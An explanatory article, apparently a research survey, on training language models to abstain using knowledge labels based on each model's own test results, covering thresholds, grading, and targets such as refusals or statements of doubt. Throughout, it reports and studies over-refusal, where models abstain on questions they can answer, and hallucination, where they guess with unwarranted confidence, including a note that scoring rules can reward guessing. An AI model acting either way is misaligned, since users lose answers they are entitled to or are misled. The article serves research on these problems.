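# Model-specific knowledge labels for teaching language models when to abstain or ask for help

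## Why the labels depend on the model being trained

A knowledge label marks a question as "known" or "unknown" to a particular language model, based on a test of whether the model can answer it. Researchers then train that model to answer the known questions and abstain on the unknown ones, usually by saying "I don't know". *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) calls this practice abstention fine-tuning, and calls the line between the questions a model can and cannot answer its knowledge boundary. Different models have different boundaries, so labels made for one model are partly wrong for another.

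During pretraining, a language model's neural network processes a vast body of text and learns to predict each next word or word fragment. Facts in the text leave traces in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from those weights alone, without documents or tools. Supervised fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far less text. People write example questions with good answers, and the developer trains the network to reproduce the answers. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which almost all of the knowledge came from pretraining, while fine-tuning taught the format of a reply. A model that has learned the format of a confident reply can produce one even when it lacks the fact. Researchers call false or made-up content in a reply a hallucination.

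### The mismatch between demonstrator and model

In a 2023 lecture at Berkeley on reinforcement learning from human feedback, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave an early account of how fine-tuning itself can cause hallucination. The technology news site The Decoder reported the argument with an example in which the fine-tuning data contain the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" and the answer "Solo". If the pretraining text included that fact, the example trains the network to state something it has stored. If not, the example trains the network to produce a plausible film title. The same correct answer can therefore teach recall or guessing, depending on whether the network has stored the fact.

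The opposite error also occurs. In The Decoder's account, Schulman added that training on wrong answers can lead a network to withhold information. A human-written "I don't know" also trains the network to withhold a fact if the network has that fact and the writer does not. The people who write fine-tuning data usually cannot see what a network has stored, so they cannot avoid either error by being careful. Having a stronger model write the answers does not help either. Schulman predicted that a small model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions and also to hallucinate more.

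The essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, on the Alignment Forum, puts the same point in terms of probability. (Behaviour cloning is training a model to imitate demonstrations, as supervised fine-tuning does.) Let x be what the demonstrator writes and h a piece of information that the demonstrator had and the model lacks. The best the model can do as an imitator is to match the overall distribution of x:

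P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Drawing x from the left-hand side is equivalent to drawing a value of h from the model's prior and then writing as if that value had been observed. The model guesses h and then writes with the demonstrator's confidence. The essay extends the argument to asking for information. An imitator asks as often as the demonstrator did, no matter how much it doesn't know, and a model that is worse than the demonstrator at mental arithmetic will use a calculator too rarely.

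Experiments support the part of the argument about guessing. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. Changing the answers in those examples therefore changes how the model responds to unfamiliar questions. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) sorted fine-tuning examples by whether the model probably already had the fact, and found that hallucination rose linearly with the number of unknown examples the model learned. Guessing also has causes besides mismatched demonstrations. The talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points to scoring rules that penalise "I don't know" as heavily as an error, so that guessing can raise a model's score but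 not lower it.

For labels to solve the problem, a network must also have an internal signal that distinguishes what it has stored from what it has not. Without one, it could only learn which kinds of question tend to get which label. In an interview on the podcast Talk RL, Schulman was fairly optimistic that models have such a signal. He argued that models assign well-calibrated probabilities to the next word fragment (what they rate at 80% happens about 80% of the time), so they probably have the information needed to judge a whole answer. He expected more trouble with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge.

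### Four questions, two models

The counts in this table are invented. Each model answers each question ten times. The model's success rate on a question, p, is the share of its answers that are correct, and the question counts as known if p is at least 0.5.

| Question | Model A: correct out of 10 | Label for A | Model B: correct out of 10 | Label for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10 | known | 10 | known |
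| What was the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo? | 9 | known | 1 | unknown |
| Which US state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013? | 0 | unknown | 8 | known |
| Which Lloyd Webber musical had its US premiere on 10 December 1993? | 2 | unknown | 0 | unknown |

Fine-tuning Model B on Model A's labels creates the same kind of mismatch as fine-tuning it on demonstrations from a human who knows different things. The labels for the first and last questions do no harm. For the Han Solo question, the target (the text that training pushes the model to produce) is "Solo", so Model B learns to guess. For the rodeo question, the target is "I don't know", so Model B learns to withhold an answer that it usually gets right.

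In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) put the same trivia questions to several models. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, answered 58.5% correctly, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 79.9%. Labels based on those answers would differ on at least a fifth of the questions, and on more if Gemma got any right that Llama missed. The researchers therefore have each model generate its own answers for its fine-tuning data.

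Knowledge labels differ from fixed collections of unanswerable questions, where the right response is the same for every model. One such collection, ALCUNA, contains questions about artificial entities created by altering the attributes of existing ones. No model can have seen these entities in pretraining, so "I don't know" is the right target for every model, without testing. Abstaining on such questions also seems to be easier. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7b-chat, an older Meta model, declined 91.67% of the ALCUNA questions when instructed to reply "I don't know" whenever it did not know, without any training to abstain. With the same instruction, it declined only about 54% of the ordinary trivia questions that had been labelled unknown based on its own test results. Some of that difference reflects strict marking,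 since one wrong answer in ten was enough to label a question unknown, but evidently a model can recognize strange questions and still miss some gaps in its own knowledge.

Refusals of harmful requests are also a separate matter, because the developer's policy determines the target response regardless of the model's success rate. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well have the facts.

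### Labels from a model's own record

Two papers from 2022 trained models on labels based on how often the models themselves answered correctly. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, wanted GPT-3 to state its confidence in each answer to arithmetic questions. Human judgements of difficulty would not have worked as labels, because GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse than people at problems like 2 × 3 × 7. So they divided arithmetic into sub-tasks by operation, number of digits and number format, drew 100 questions from each, and recorded how many GPT-3 got right. That percentage became the confidence target for every question in the sub-task, so if GPT-3 solved 21 of the 100, the target was "21%".

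These labels were specific to one model, but they were assigned by type of question rather than for each question. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that "10 × 10 = 100" might therefore get a low-confidence label because GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplication. Even so, what GPT-3 learned from the labels carried over in part to new material. After training on addition and subtraction, its stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0 on questions with several correct answers, against 34.1 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant guess (15.5 against 15.3).

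Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, labelled individual questions by sampling 30 answers to each. If 20 were correct and 10 wrong, the training data included 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know", approximating a success rate of two thirds. An extra output on the model learned to predict this rate, which they called P(IK), for "I know". This prediction could be used to decide when to abstain, though the model did not learn to abstain itself.

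Kadavath and colleagues also recognized that a model might predict P(IK) well only because it had learned which questions are hard for everybody. To check, they compared two models, A and B, with identical architecture and roughly equal ability but different pretraining data. In the trivia test set, A alone answered 650 questions correctly, and B alone answered 826. On A's 650, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On B's 826, it was 0.477 for B and 0.408 for A. Each model gave higher scores to the questions only it got right, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

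They then trained each model to predict the other's record as well as its own, and measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen known question above a randomly chosen unknown one (0.5 is chance). Both models scored 0.863 on A's record. On B's record, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. P(IK) therefore reflects some self-knowledge, but much of what it captures seems to be the general difficulty of the question. This is the most serious objection to model-specific labels, because if only difficulty mattered, one shared set of labels would work for every model, with the cut-off adjusted for each model's ability.

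### Training on another model's labels

Cheng and colleagues tested the objection more directly by training a model to abstain based on another model's failures. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, ten times, and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were correct. The training target for known questions was one of the model's own correct answers, and for the rest it was a fixed sentence saying that the model didn't know the answer. This gave 78,899 training examples. They built two more training sets in the same way from the results of two models of about the same size, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and Baichuan2-7B-chat, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on each set separately. The table shows the outcomes on 11,313 held-out questions as percentages of all questions, with "known" and "unknown" defined by Llama's own results on the ten-answer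 test.

| Source of the training labels | Correct answers | Abstentions on unknown questions | Abstentions on known questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 28.57 | 46.19 | 19.24 | 6.00 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 18.35 | 50.65 | 27.68 | 3.31 |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 8.85 | 53.07 | 36.37 | 1.71 |

Cheng and colleagues add the first two outcomes together into a "truthful" rate, which is about 75% with the model's own labels, 69% with Mistral's and 62% with Baichuan's. Instructing the model to admit ignorance, without any fine-tuning, gave 67%, so fine-tuning on Baichuan's labels was worse than not fine-tuning at all. The borrowed labels reduced wrong answers but sharply increased over-refusal, which is abstaining on questions the model could have answered. This over-refusal is a measure of the concealment described in the mismatch argument. Llama's own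 test marked 45.05% of the questions as known. The model already abstained on 43% of these after training on its own labels, and this rose to 61% with Mistral's labels and 81% with Baichuan's.

It is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from labels attached to the wrong questions, because the borrowed sets also contained more "I don't know" targets than Llama's own set. A model trained on more refusals tends to refuse more, whichever questions they are attached to. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but still conclude that model-specific labels are necessary, noting that correct answers fell far below the share of known questions in the data. That also happened with Llama's own labels, though less severely (28.57% against 45.05%). A cleaner experiment would keep the proportion of refusals equal across the three sets and change only which questions carry them. The current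 result is good evidence against using another model's labels unadjusted, but weaker evidence about how much of the benefit comes from matching each label to the model's own gaps.

### The method in four steps

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the usual procedure in two stages. The first finds the questions a model gets wrong, and the second trains the model on refusals for those questions. These stages can be divided into four steps.

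1. Test. Put each training question to the initial model, meaning the model as it stands before this round of fine-tuning, and compare its answers with reference answers.
2. Label. Mark the question known if the success rate reaches a chosen threshold, and unknown if it does not.
3. Write targets. Give each known question a correct answer as its target. Give each unknown question an abstention or, as in R-Tuning, an answer followed by an expression of doubt.
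4. Train. Fine-tune the same model on these pairs of questions and targets, which Zhang and colleagues call refusal-aware instruction tuning. Every update moves the model a little further from the one that took the test, so some labels may go stale before training ends.

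## Testing what a model knows and setting the threshold

Researchers cannot tell what a model knows from its training data, even with full access to it, because a model does not memorize everything in its training text and cannot always use what it has memorized (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023, *Alignment for Honesty*). They therefore ask the model questions and count the correct answers. The count depends on which questions they ask, how they word the prompt, how many answers they sample and how they grade them. The label also depends on the threshold they set for counting a question as known. Papers differ on all of these, so a question that counts as known in one paper could count as unknown in another, even for the same model.

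### Collecting the answers

Many of the tests use TriviaQA, whose questions have short answers that a program can check. Cheng and colleagues used all 87,622 questions in its training set, and Yang and colleagues sampled 8,000. Zhang and colleagues used several datasets, including ParaRel, which covers simple facts such as a politician's citizenship, and MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The choice of dataset affects the balance of labels. Llama-2-7b-chat passed the ten-answer test on about 45% of the held-out TriviaQA questions but only 24.65% of the questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

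The TriviaQA prompt in *GRAIT* (2025), a paper on refusal-aware instruction tuning, has three solved examples followed by the real question, each under the instruction "Answer the following question as simple as possible." The examples show the model that it can give just the answer, which makes grading easier. Yang and colleagues note that a model may miss a rephrased question that it would otherwise get right. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's developers tried five prompt wordings on MMLU and found their models' scores robust to the change. But knowledge labels are assigned to individual questions, and some of those answers can change from right to wrong, and others from wrong to right, while the average stays steady.

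Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next word fragment, so it gives the same answer every time it is asked the same question. At temperature 1 it draws fragments according to the probabilities it assigns them, and lower temperatures favour the more probable fragments more strongly. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "Lyon" 40%, and Paris is right. Its success rate is 100% at temperature 0, about 64% at 0.7 and 60% at 1. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) samples at 0.7. Cheng and colleagues sampled at 1 to test what a model knew, but evaluated most of their trained models at 0, where a model can reliably give an answer that it gave only six times in ten during the test.

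Researchers most often sample ten answers per question, though Zhang and colleagues' main method uses only one and Kadavath and colleagues used 30. The standard error of a success rate estimated from n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate. When p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.16 with ten answers and 0.09 with 30, so tripling the number of answers does not quite halve it. Even with ten answers per question, Cheng and colleagues had to generate and grade more than 870,000 for the TriviaQA training questions alone.

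### Grading the answers

The grader that needs the least computation is a program that looks for the reference answer anywhere in the model's reply. Cheng and colleagues chose it because, in a comparison by Cunxiang Wang and colleagues, it agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and more than 80% of the time on Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues look for the answer only in the first few word fragments of the reply. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) requires an exact match. Exact matching rejects correct answers given in a full sentence, while searching the whole reply accepts "Lyon, not Paris" when the answer is Paris.

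*What Models Know* scores each reply from 0 to 1 with ROUGE-L, a measure of its word overlap with the reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order, then combines the share of the reply and the share of the reference that this sequence covers. A reply counts as correct if it scores above a cut-off, which is 0.35 for one dataset (HaluEval) and 0.6 for two others (MedQA and SciQ). The cut-off is hard to place because right and wrong replies can get the same score. In an invented example, the reference is "George Washington". The reply "The first president was George Washington" covers all of the reference, but only two of its six words match, so it scores 0.5. The reply "George Bush" also scores 0.5, because the one matching word is half of the reply and half of the reference. No cut-off can separate these two replies, so both would be marked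 correct at 0.35 and incorrect at 0.6.

A second language model can judge meaning instead of counting matching words. *What Models Know* also tries this, with Google's Gemma-3 12B as judge. Yang and colleagues supplemented string matching with ChatGPT because chat models tend to give long replies, which make exact matching and ROUGE-L less reliable. ChatGPT first extracted a short answer from the reply, then rated its consistency with the reference from 0 to 1.

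Sampling more answers does not remove grading errors. A model that knows a fact tends to state it the same way each time, so if the reference list lacks that spelling, the model fails all ten attempts and the question gets the label "unknown".

### Where to put the pass mark

The success rate p is, strictly, the share of answers the model would get right over a very long run of samples. If the grader accepts k answers out of n, then k/n is an estimate of p, which Yang and colleagues call the expected accuracy. The question counts as known if

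k/n ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. Yang and colleagues used ten answers and τ = 0.1, so one correct answer was enough. The invented table in the previous section used τ = 0.5, and Cheng and colleagues used τ = 1. Zhang and colleagues' single attempt has no threshold to choose, because the one answer is either right or wrong.

If the samples are independent, the chance of getting at least m right out of n follows from the binomial distribution:

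P(k ≥ m) = Σⱼ₌ₘⁿ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. For "at least one right" out of ten, this reduces to 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. With p = 0.1 the result is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 1 − 0.349, or about 65%. The table gives the chance that a question gets the label "known" under each rule.

| Success rate p | One attempt | At least one of ten | At least five of ten | All ten |
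|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 97% | 15% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | almost 100% | 95% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 35% |

When the model answers each question ten times and one correct answer is enough for a "known" label, a question that it gets wrong 90% of the time will still be labeled known 65% of the time, and fine-tuning will then push the model to answer it. If all ten answers must be correct, a question that the model gets right 90% of the time will be labeled unknown 65% of the time, and the model will learn to abstain on it. A question has an even chance of being labeled known when the model's success rate on it is about 7% under "at least one right", 45% under "at least half" and 93% under "all ten".

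On average, a single attempt per question marks 10% of questions with p = 0.1 as known and 90% of those with p = 0.9, where p is the probability that the model answers correctly. But the label for any one question is partly luck. If a researcher ran the test twice, the two labels would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% at p = 0.1 or 0.9 and 50% at p = 0.5.

The number of samples also changes how hard the lenient and strict rules are to pass. A question that the model answers correctly 10% of the time passes "at least one right" 41% of the time with five samples, 65% with ten and 96% with 30. "All right" gets harder to pass as the number grows. Of these rules, only "at least half" separates questions more sharply around a fixed success rate as the samples increase. It also tolerates random mistakes by the grader. If the grader independently misjudges one answer in twenty, then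 with ten samples, 40% of the questions that the model always gets wrong would pass "at least one right", and 40% of those it always gets right would fail "all right". "At least half" would misclassify fewer than one in 10,000 of these questions.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so none of this shows that it is one half. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the model is correct with probability p, answering is worth p − c(1 − p) on average, which beats abstaining when p > c/(1 + c). The threshold should therefore be 0.5 if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and 0.9 if it does nine times as much harm. Yang and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 suits applications where a wrong answer does only a ninth as much harm as a right one does good.

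Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels from ten different thresholds. As the threshold rose, the model gave fewer correct answers but abstained correctly on more questions. The truthful rate, which adds the two together, also rose, and they concluded that a high threshold makes the model more truthful. Part of the rise may come from the metric, because a stricter threshold marks more test questions as unknown, and every abstention on those counts as truthful. Under the strictest threshold, a model that refused every question would have a truthful rate of 54.95%.

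They also trained a model that lets users set how cautious it should be after training. They combined the ten sets of labels with an eleventh made up entirely of refusals, and put a stated confidence level in front of each question. At the most cautious of the ten thresholds, this model had a truthful rate of 75.91%, compared with 74.75% for a model trained only on that threshold's labels.

Another option is to use two cut-offs and leave out the questions in between. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025), which trains a model to abstain by altering its internal activations, counts a question as known if at least seven of ten answers are correct and unknown if fewer than three are correct. (The paper says "less than 3 are incorrect" for unknown questions, evidently a slip.) Changing the threshold had little effect on how much hallucination fell, but a measure of hallucination does not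 capture over-refusal, the usual drawback of a strict threshold. The section on borderline questions discusses further problems with questions near the boundary.

### Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions

A model that knows nothing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time, so a single attempt marks a quarter of its unknown questions as known. Zhang and colleagues' results on MMLU suggest that a model trained on such labels can learn to abstain often without learning which questions it can answer. Before fine-tuning, OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, scored 21.22% on test questions from the subjects used in training. That is slightly below chance, so almost all of its "known" labels in those subjects were probably lucky guesses. After they fine-tuned it to express ignorance on the questions it had failed, it attempted only 5.79% of the test questions and got 21.99% of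 those right. On ParaRel, where a blind guess rarely succeeds, the same model attempted 44.65% of the questions after fine-tuning and got 82.79% of those right. Before fine-tuning, it had answered 36.23% of all the questions correctly.

Stronger models also get some "known" labels by luck. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share s of the questions and picks at random from the four options on the rest. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)/4. LLaMA-13B scored 41.41% on the same MMLU questions, which gives s = 22%. The other 19 percentage points would be luck, and nearly half of the model's "known" labels would be wrong. This is a rough estimate, because real models can often rule out an option or two.

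Repeated sampling helps if the model's guesses vary. With ten independent guesses on a four-option question, a model passes an "at least one right" rule 94% of the time, "at least half" 8% of the time and "all ten" about once in a million. But a model that always picks option C when it is unsure will give the same guess ten times, and about a quarter of those questions will pass even the strictest rule. Zhu and colleagues instead use the probability that the model assigns to the correct option as its success rate. If the model gives all four options equal probability, its success rate is 0.25, well below a threshold of one half. This method doesn't catch a strong preference for one letter either. Shuffling the options between attempts would catch it, because the model's choice would then move from one answer to another.

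### Labels without reference answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested a method, R-Tuning-U, that labels questions without checking the answers at all. It samples ten answers at temperature 0.7 and measures how much they disagree, using entropy:

u = −Σⱼ p(aⱼ | q) ln p(aⱼ | q)

Here p(aⱼ | q) is the share of the ten answers to question q that are aⱼ. If all ten are the same, u is 0. If seven give one answer, two give another and one gives a third, u is 0.80. Ten different answers give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. R-Tuning-U then ranks all the training questions by entropy and marks the most uncertain half as unknown. This labelling needs no reference answers, but R-Tuning-U's training targets still include them, each followed by a statement that the model is sure or unsure.

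The method always cuts the ranking in the middle, so it labels half the questions "unknown" however much the model knows. Suppose a model knows 90% of the questions and entropy ranks them perfectly. The uncertain half then contains the 10% it doesn't know and another 40% that it does, so four in five of the "unknown" labels are wrong. If the model knows only 10%, four in five of the "known" labels are wrong. A question's label also depends on the rest of the dataset, since adding harder questions can move it from the uncertain half to the certain half while the model's answers stay the same. A fixed entropy cut-off would avoid both problems, but someone would have to choose it and check the choice against at least some reference answers.

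Another weakness would remain with a fixed cut-off. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times out of ten, its answers have an entropy of 0, and the method labels the question as known. Yang and colleagues distinguish world knowledge, which is generally accepted facts, from model knowledge, which is whatever the model has learned, true or false. Agreement between samples is evidence only of model knowledge. They suspect that false beliefs are uncommon on general trivia, where a widely used model's wrong answer is more likely to be invented than learned. Invented answers tend to vary from sample to sample, so entropy can detect them. The method should do worse on popular misconceptions, which many texts repeat.

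Entropy can also be too high for a model that knows the answer, because a program may count "JFK", "Kennedy" and "John F. Kennedy" as different answers. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by converting each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averaging the similarity between all pairs. They use this measure of certainty alongside correctness to distinguish a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer from one that gives different wrong answers.

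Zhang and colleagues compared models trained on entropy labels with models trained on correctness labels by average precision, a score that is high when a model is most confident in the answers it gets right. The entropy labels did better in all six comparisons on ParaRel, by 0.1 to 3.6 points. On MMLU they did better in only two of six, and the largest model scored 2.9 points lower with them on familiar subjects and 4.8 lower on new ones. However, the entropy labels drew on ten answers per question and the correctness labels on only one, so the ParaRel gains may come as much from the extra samples as from any advantage of measuring agreement instead of correctness. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, sampled repeatedly for both kinds of estimate and got better results from the one based on reference answers, so it seems sensible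 to use reference answers where they exist.

Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that labels partly record how hard a question is in general, as the results of Kadavath and colleagues had suggested. They asked a different model, GPT-3.5, the same questions and measured the entropy of its answers. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, GPT-3.5's answers varied more on the questions the tested model had got wrong.

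### Two developers' recipes from 2024

Meta and Microsoft both described labelling procedures of this kind in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta's developers took a snippet of the pretraining data, prompted Llama 3 to write a factual question about it, and sampled several answers from Llama 3. The model then graded the answers for correctness against the snippet, and separately for how informative they were. When the answers were consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which became training data.

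The recipe needs no trivia dataset, and it tests the model only on material that was in its training text. The model grades its own answers by checking them against the snippet, so the grading doesn't depend on the model remembering the fact. The word "consistently" makes the rule lenient, since a question with mixed results gets no refusal. Because the answers must also be informative, questions that the model already answers vaguely or evasively get no refusal either. Meta gives neither the number of samples nor a numerical threshold. The developers warn that pretraining data can be wrong, in which case a correct answer could fail the test, so they also collected a small set of labelled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

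Microsoft's developers had a similar aim for Phi-4, a small model. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) says that without such training, the model would "almost never admit to ignorance" and would make up a plausible name if asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player. The developers started from trivia questions such as those in TriviaQA and ran Phi-4 several times on each to estimate its success rate. GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, wrote a correct answer and a refusal for each question. The developers then used supervised fine-tuning to train Phi-4 to give the correct answer if the base model was usually right and the refusal if it was usually wrong. The report doesn't define "usually" or give the number of runs.

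The developers also published an answer-checking prompt. It instructs the grader to compare the submission with the answer key and its listed alternatives, without trying to solve the question, and to return true, false or uncertain. The "uncertain" option lets developers set doubtful cases aside before they become labels.

Phi-4's next stage of training used a more lenient rule. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. If the base model sometimes got a question right, the developers preferred the correct answer to a refusal, and if it sometimes got the question wrong, they preferred a refusal to the wrong answer. A question with a success rate of 0.3 would presumably have had a refusal as its target in the first stage, but in the second it qualified for both pairs. Ranking correct answers above refusals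 and refusals above errors requires no threshold, but it doesn't determine whether the model should attempt the question.

GPT-4o also turned each trivia question into one that nobody could answer, for example by replacing Amelia Earhart with an invented Edgar Greenwood in a question about crossing the Atlantic. The target response to these questions was always a refusal, so, as with the artificial entities in ALCUNA, there was no need to test what the model knew. Meta's procedure includes no such questions, because it draws every question from a text that the model has seen.

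Both recipes are now dated, and neither is evidence of how leading developers label their data today. More recent research has begun to move away from a single round of testing before training. *KARL* (2026) estimates what the model knows from groups of answers sampled during reinforcement learning, and *Purging the Gray Zone* builds its training data from the model's internal beliefs.

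## What the model is trained to say on questions it failed

After researchers label a question as unknown to the model, they choose what to teach the model to say. They can replace the answer with "I don't know", keep the correct answer and add a statement of doubt, or have the model state how confident it is. They can also train it on pairs of replies in which abstaining ranks above a wrong answer. Some of these methods teach the model the missing fact along with the doubt, and all of them affect how it responds to other questions it can't answer.

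### One question under five methods

Zhang and colleagues' test questions include "What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in?" The answer is physics, but a model with ordinary fine-tuning replied "Music". The table uses invented counts to show what five methods would teach a model that gets this question right in none of ten attempts, or in two of ten.

| Method | None of ten correct | Two of ten correct |
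|---|---|---|
| Replacement, with a threshold of 0.5 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| R-Tuning, main version | "Physics", then "I am unsure" | Usually the same, but R-Tuning tests each question only once |
| Numerical confidence (Yang and colleagues) | An apology for being unable to answer | A statement of 20% confidence, then "physics" |
| Multisample (Yang and colleagues) | Ten copies of the apology | Eight copies of the apology and two of "physics" |
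| Preference pair | A refusal ranks above "music" | "Physics" ranks above "music" |

When the model is right two times in ten, replacement teaches it to abstain, while numerical confidence and the preference pair both make it more likely to answer "physics".

### R-Tuning keeps the correct answer

Zhang and colleagues use the initial model's single attempt at each training question to sort the questions into a certain set, D₁, which it answered correctly, and an uncertain set, D₀, which it got wrong. Every training example contains the question, the reference answer and the prompt "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" Examples from D₁ end with "I am sure" and those from D₀ with "I am unsure". The researchers call this padding because it adds to the original target without removing anything.

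Fine-tuning minimises the standard cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here t₁, t₂, … are the word fragments of the example, and T is the number of fragments. The loss is low when the model gives each fragment a high probability given the ones before it. Zhang and colleagues count only the fragments of the answer and the statement of certainty in the sum, not those of the question. Training on a D₀ example therefore pushes the model both to answer "physics" and to say it is unsure of that answer.

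At test time the model answers first. The researchers then add the "are you sure" prompt and the words "I am", and the model completes the sentence. The confidence value is a weighted combination of the probability of that completion and the probability of the answer. The model doesn't abstain by itself, so the user has to choose a confidence threshold and discard answers that fall below it.

The main evaluation avoids choosing a level by scoring the whole ranking. It sorts the answers from most to least confident. Precision, P(k), is the share of the top k answers that are correct, and recall, R(k), is the share of all the correct answers that appear in the top k. Average precision (AP) is, in its usual form,

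AP = Σₖ₌₁ⁿ [R(k) − R(k−1)] P(k), with R(0) = 0

Suppose a model gives four answers, two of them correct, and we rank them from most to least confident. Average precision (AP) is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 if the correct answers come first and second, ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 0.83 if they come first and third, and ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ½ = 0.42 if they come last. Ranking a long list at random gives an AP close to the model's accuracy, so a model can raise its AP by getting more answers right as well as by better judging which ones are right.

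Zhang and colleagues trained three models on half of the subject areas in ParaRel or MMLU, with one pass through the data, then tested them on both halves. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the same questions and answers without the statements of certainty. Each cell gives the AP in per cent for R-Tuning, then for ordinary fine-tuning.

| Test questions | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
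|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar areas | 93.2 / 92.9 | 93.6 / 93.3 | 94.4 / 94.0 |
| ParaRel, new areas | 69.4 / 68.4 | 74.6 / 78.1 | 77.3 / 64.1 |
| MMLU, familiar areas | 25.0 / 24.2 | 59.1 / 58.2 | 68.9 / 51.9 |
| MMLU, new areas | 24.8 / 26.1 | 68.7 / 66.4 | 77.4 / 67.4 |

R-Tuning did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, but nearly all of the gain comes from LLaMA-13B, which improved by 10 to 17 points on three of its four tests. The other differences range from 3.5 points worse to 2.3 points better. OpenLLaMA-3B's scores on MMLU are about what random guesses in a random order would get.

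In a more impressive comparison, Zhang and colleagues had the ordinarily fine-tuned models answer each test question ten times, took the most common answer, and used its share of the ten as the confidence. R-Tuning scored higher in all twelve cases, although it answers each question only once. Ties may explain part of the difference, since the share can take only ten values and many questions get the same confidence.

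They also trained models on a mixture of five datasets. R-Tuning again had the higher AP, both on those five and on HaluEval, which was not in the mixture, and the researchers concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. On three collections of unanswerable questions, models trained with the single-answer version of R-Tuning declined 87% to 99% of the questions, while those with ordinary fine-tuning declined 1% to 35%. These collections contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused every question would have scored 100%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses a fairer test, comparing several fine-tuning methods on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The method that caught the most unanswerable questions also had the lowest precision, meaning that a larger share of its refusals were of answerable questions.

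### Two methods with one name

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answer to each question in D₀ with one of 16 phrases, such as "The answer is unknown." They called this version R-Tuning-R, and the attempt rates in the previous section's discussion of lucky guesses come from it.

On familiar areas of ParaRel, LLaMA-13B attempted 44.0% of the questions after training on replacement targets and got 87.1% of those right, so it answered 38% of all questions correctly and 6% incorrectly. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same model got 67% right and 33% wrong. Replacement removed most of the errors but also about two-fifths of the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues preferred padding because replacement discards reference answers the model could learn from, and because a bare refusal leaves no answer to rank by confidence.

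Later papers often use the name R-Tuning for replacement. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, for example, "R-tuning" trains the model to respond to unknown questions with a refusal such as "I don't know". The R-Tuning baseline in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* instead keeps the response and appends the doubt, as Zhang and colleagues did. A published R-Tuning score can therefore come from either method. Replacement's very high refusal rates, discussed in the next section, are not evidence about padding.

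### The cost of teaching missing facts

Padding trains the model on every reference answer, including facts it may not know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, researchers at the Technion and Google measured the effect of such training on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked each question using ten prompts with different solved examples, taking one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5 for each prompt. A question counted as unknown only if all 170 answers were wrong. They then trained the model for up to 50 epochs on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions, always with the correct answer as the target.

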